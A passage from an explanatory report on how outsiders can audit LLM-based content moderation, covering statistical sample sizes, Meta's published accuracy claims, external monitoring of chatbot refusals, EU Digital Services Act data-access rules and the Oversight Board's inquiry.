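The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. Suppose the old system is wrong in 5% of cases and the new one makes 13% fewer mistakes, so its error rate is 4.35%. The formula then gives about 16,550 cases per system. The number depends heavily on the starting rate:

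| Old error rate | New error rate, 13% lower | Cases needed per system |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.87% | 86,000 |
| 5% | 4.35% | 16,550 |
| 9% | 7.83% | 8,800 |

An audit needs fewer cases if both systems judge the same ones. In the 5% example, about 8,100 cases are enough if both systems are wrong on the same 2.5% of all cases. The auditor can also count how many verdicts changed between the systems, which matters because two equally accurate systems can disagree about individual posts (predictive multiplicity).

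Long-term averages can hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says a bug more than doubled the number of false positives during "a very brief period" of late 2025, but doesn't say how long it lasted or how many posts it affected. If wrongful removals doubled for three days, the total for the quarter would rise by only about 3%. To catch such a fault, a platform needs daily monitoring with alarms that people investigate. When Pinterest's figures jump, its staff rerun the labelling on the same items and send those that most affected the figures to policy experts before accepting the change as real.

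### Meta's figures

Meta publishes more about its accuracy than it once did, but mostly as totals. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the end of June 2026, its reported precision rose from over 90% to about 91% on Facebook and from over 87% to about 92% on Instagram. A sample of roughly 3,100 removals is enough to estimate a figure like 91% to within one percentage point, so Meta can easily measure changes as large as the one it reports for Instagram.

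The cause of the improvement is less clear. The figures combine older classifiers, human reviewers and newer models, so they provide little evidence about the LLMs alone. Meta had also begun to use automation more selectively in 2025 to allow more speech, and a platform can raise its precision by leaving borderline posts up. The measurement covers most enforcement actions, and Meta describes the result as a global estimate, which could hide poor precision in a less common language.

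Meta credits LLMs more directly for a fall in prohibited nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. LLMs may well have caused the fall, but Meta had announced in March that AI tools would help measure prevalence from its next reports onward, so the change in measurement could also have contributed. Such changes can have large effects. In late 2025 Instagram's figure for the same violation rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Meta could separate the two effects by labelling one old sample with both methods and publishing the difference.

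The results Meta published in March 2026 came from early tests in particular areas. A system for detecting adult sexual solicitation found more than twice as much violating content as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. If the starting error rate was 5%, about 590 cases per system would clearly show a 60% reduction, so a small test could support the claim about fewer mistakes. Meta didn't publish the number of cases or how it chose them. For the scams, it didn't say how many legitimate messages or pages the system also blocked.

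In November 2026, Meta reported that its newer systems, on average, made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. The reduction in mistakes is much smaller than the 60% reported in March, probably because the average includes areas where the models do only slightly better than people or do worse.

The claim could also mean several things. Suppose there are 150 violations, and human reviewers remove 100 of them along with 10 harmless posts. The newer system removes 110 violations. The number of harmless posts it removes then depends on what Meta counted as a mistake:

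| What fell by 13% | Violations removed | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| (Human reviewers, for comparison) | 100 | 10 |
| The number of wrongful removals | 110 | 8.7 |
| The share of removals that are wrong | 110 | 9.4 |
| All wrong verdicts, including missed violations | 110 | 12.2 |

In the last row, the system makes fewer mistakes overall than people did but removes more harmless posts. The Meta statement quoted by Harrison Dupré includes the phrase "when enforcing against violating content", which fits the first two readings better, but only Meta can confirm which reading it intended.

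To check either set of claims, an outsider would need:

- Meta's definition of a mistake, and the total it divided by
- the number of cases, their dates and how Meta selected them
- who provided the reference labels, whether they knew the model's verdict, and how often they disagreed
- who the human reviewers in the comparison were, and how much time and context they had
- results for each policy area and language, with margins of error
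- the model version, prompt and threshold, and whether the same version is now live
- the results of every test, including those the model failed

Some versions of a moderation model will test well by luck. If a company tries twenty versions and reports the best result, that figure will tend to overstate how well that version performs later.

Critics' takedown counts also have limits. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the 2025 monthly rate. Some of the increase may come from more people knowing where to report a takedown, and the count doesn't show how many of the accounts had broken a rule. Auditors can still use it to decide where to look.

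### Monitoring models from outside

Outsiders can also query a model themselves. A study by Dai and colleagues used this approach and detected unannounced changes in how OpenAI's models handled Israel and abortion. The study was limited to the filtering of chatbot output and a general moderation service, and did not audit a social platform's decisions.

The team used a fixed version of each of its 3,121 Wikipedia pages so that later edits couldn't affect the results. Every two weeks, software asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page. It counted a reply as a refusal if it was an error message or contained a phrase from a list of typical refusals. DeepSeek received the pages in both English and Chinese. Each week, the team also sent the pages directly to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which scores text for several kinds of harm.

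These are the refusal rates in September 2025. For the endpoint, they are the share of pages it flagged.

| System | All pages | Topics often censored in China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |

Violence was the reason for 81.5% of the endpoint's flags, including one on a biography of Joe Biden that described the car crash in which his first wife and daughter died. A platform that removed everything the endpoint flagged would lose a good deal of history and news.

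The changes over time were large in percentage terms but involved few pages. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks. GPT-5's rate for abortion rose from zero to 20%, which was two pages out of about ten. To check whether chance could explain such a small increase, the team reran some of the abortion-related pages 100 times each on GPT-4.1, whose refusals had also increased. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused a control page on skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular checks.

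A single query can therefore give the wrong impression of a borderline page. The team also has no repeated runs from before the increase, so it can confirm that GPT-4.1 was refusing these pages consistently, but not how often it would have refused them a month earlier. The team concludes that refusals on abortion probably did increase. It acknowledges that it is speculating when it suggests that events such as a bill in Texas may have prompted the change.

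The definition of a refusal is also uncertain. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, even after the team had shortened the pages and tried again, yet the model repeated hundreds of longer pages. The published refusal rates leave out replies that only appear to comply, such as a summary in place of the text. Newer models produce more of these, so a falling refusal rate can partly reflect a change in the style of replies. The team also had to write an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1.

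Running all the chatbot checks weekly for a year would cost about $11,000 to $14,000. Repeating every query 100 times would raise this to more than a million dollars. A sensible compromise is to run each query once and repeat only those where something seems to have changed, though this misses changes on pages where the single query happened to return the usual answer.

A platform's own moderation model is harder to test this way because it usually has no public interface. An outsider would have to post test material from real accounts, which may break the platform's rules and expose other users to harmful posts. They also couldn't tell whether a removal came from a model, a hash match or a person.

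### What European law opens up

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders more information about moderation decisions. Article 17 requires a platform that restricts a post or account to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must identify the rule and facts behind the decision and disclose any use of automation. Article 24 requires all but the smallest platforms to submit these statements, with personal data removed, to a public database.

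The database lets researchers count decisions and compare platforms, but it doesn't contain the posts, so no one can use it to check whether a removal was right. A statement also doesn't have to name the model, its version or the prompt, so a decision reported as automated could have come from a keyword filter or from the latest LLM.

The early entries varied in quality. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, in late 2023 and early 2024. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, with the most at X. These results predate most LLM moderation, and platforms may have improved their reporting since. They are still a reason to check the database against other sources.

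The Act also requires regular transparency reports. Under Article 15, these must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. Under Article 42, the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report these indicators for each official EU language, which is close to the breakdown missing from Meta's global figures. But the Act doesn't specify how to measure the error rate, and a platform that used the share of decisions reversed on appeal would report a very misleading figure.

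The reports have become easier to compare. Common templates applied to data from July 2025 onward, and the first reports to use them were due in early 2026. Meta moved its worldwide reports to a half-yearly schedule in 2026 to match the European ones. Meta says its European reports also cover government requests, by country and alleged violation, and removals made after users and trusted flaggers reported content.

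Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the results. The auditors can demand internal data and question staff, so they could in principle draw their own random sample of a model's decisions. But they have to cover all of a platform's duties under the Act, and moderation accuracy is only one part of these. The platform also chooses the auditor, which gives the auditor a commercial reason to be lenient, despite the Act's rules on independence.

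Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act may be the most useful provision for studying how models moderate content. Since October 29, 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. The detailed rules mention data about moderation systems and archives of moderated content, so a researcher could ask for a random sample of removed posts together with the prompts and model versions. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger trade secrets or security. It is likely to do this for prompts, since they would help people evade the model.

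Researchers have a separate right to public data, such as posts that anyone can see, and the European Commission has begun to enforce it. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too difficult. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers. However, public data is of limited use for studying wrongful removals, because a removed post is no longer public. Researchers have to collect posts early and check later which have disappeared, and even then they can't tell whether the platform removed a post or its author deleted it.

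Britain has somewhat similar rules. Under the Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can require transparency reports from the largest services, demand information and order a report by an outside expert. A 2025 law allows ministers to create a right of access for researchers, but the details depend on later regulations. In 2021, US senators proposed such a right in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which Congress had not passed by the end of 2025.

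### The Oversight Board's inquiry

Meta has also given one outside body, the Oversight Board, "early, confidential access" to the deployment of its new LLM-based enforcement system. On October 1, 2026, the Board announced research on how companies can use LLMs for moderation while respecting human rights. The Board will draw on this access and on its six years of reviewing Meta's decisions.

A call for public comments covered how LLM moderation compares with classifiers and human reviewers, how to send difficult cases to people, and how to test and audit these systems. It also covered languages with little training data, images, video and audio, and what to tell users. In response, CyberWell (2026) highlighted popular accounts that repeatedly spread hateful content and uneven enforcement against them. An audit that counts each post once would give such accounts little weight, while one that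 counts views would give them a lot.

The Board plans a report with guidance for all companies. It hasn't said whether the report will include error rates for Meta's system, what data Meta has shared, or whether the Board can draw its own samples. When Meta announced its plans in March, the Board called for independent oversight of the transition and enough data to assess performance. With confidential access, the Board can learn things that no outsider could, but other researchers won't be able to check its conclusions unless it publishes its methods and at least the summary figures. Outside checks also matter because Meta funds the Board, through a trust intended to protect its independence.

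### Comparing the kinds of access

| Access | What an auditor can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside queries | Submit the same test posts repeatedly and compare verdicts | No real traffic, and often no access to the platform's own model |
| Shared data | Measure wrongful removals and missed violations on real posts, if the platform provides both | The platform prepares the data, and the auditor can't easily tell what is missing |
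| Full internal access | Draw samples, read prompts and logs, and rerun the model with one detail changed | Few people get it, and confidentiality can prevent others from checking the results |

Having outsiders query a model is the best way to notice a sudden change in it, because they don't need the company's permission. This method suits models that companies sell to the public, including those that small platforms rent for moderation.

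Shared data is better for estimating error rates, provided that the auditor controls the sampling. If the platform chooses which 9,500 removals to hand over, the formula for the margin of error no longer applies. As a safeguard, the platform can publish a numbered list of all its decisions in coded form before the auditor picks numbers at random. This makes it hard for the platform to swap out embarrassing cases later. The data must also include posts the platform left up, because missed violations don't appear in a file of removals.

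Auditors generally need internal access to find out why a model wrongly removed a post. Only someone who can rerun the same model with the same prompt can establish whether the cause was an ambiguous rule, a model update or the user's birthplace. An auditor with that access could also verify the 13% claim within weeks, since the platform already has the cases and the logs. The main expense would be human labeling, which would be minor for a company that moderates billions of posts. At five minutes per case, reviewing 16,550 cases would take about 1,400 hours, or 2,800 if two people judged each one.
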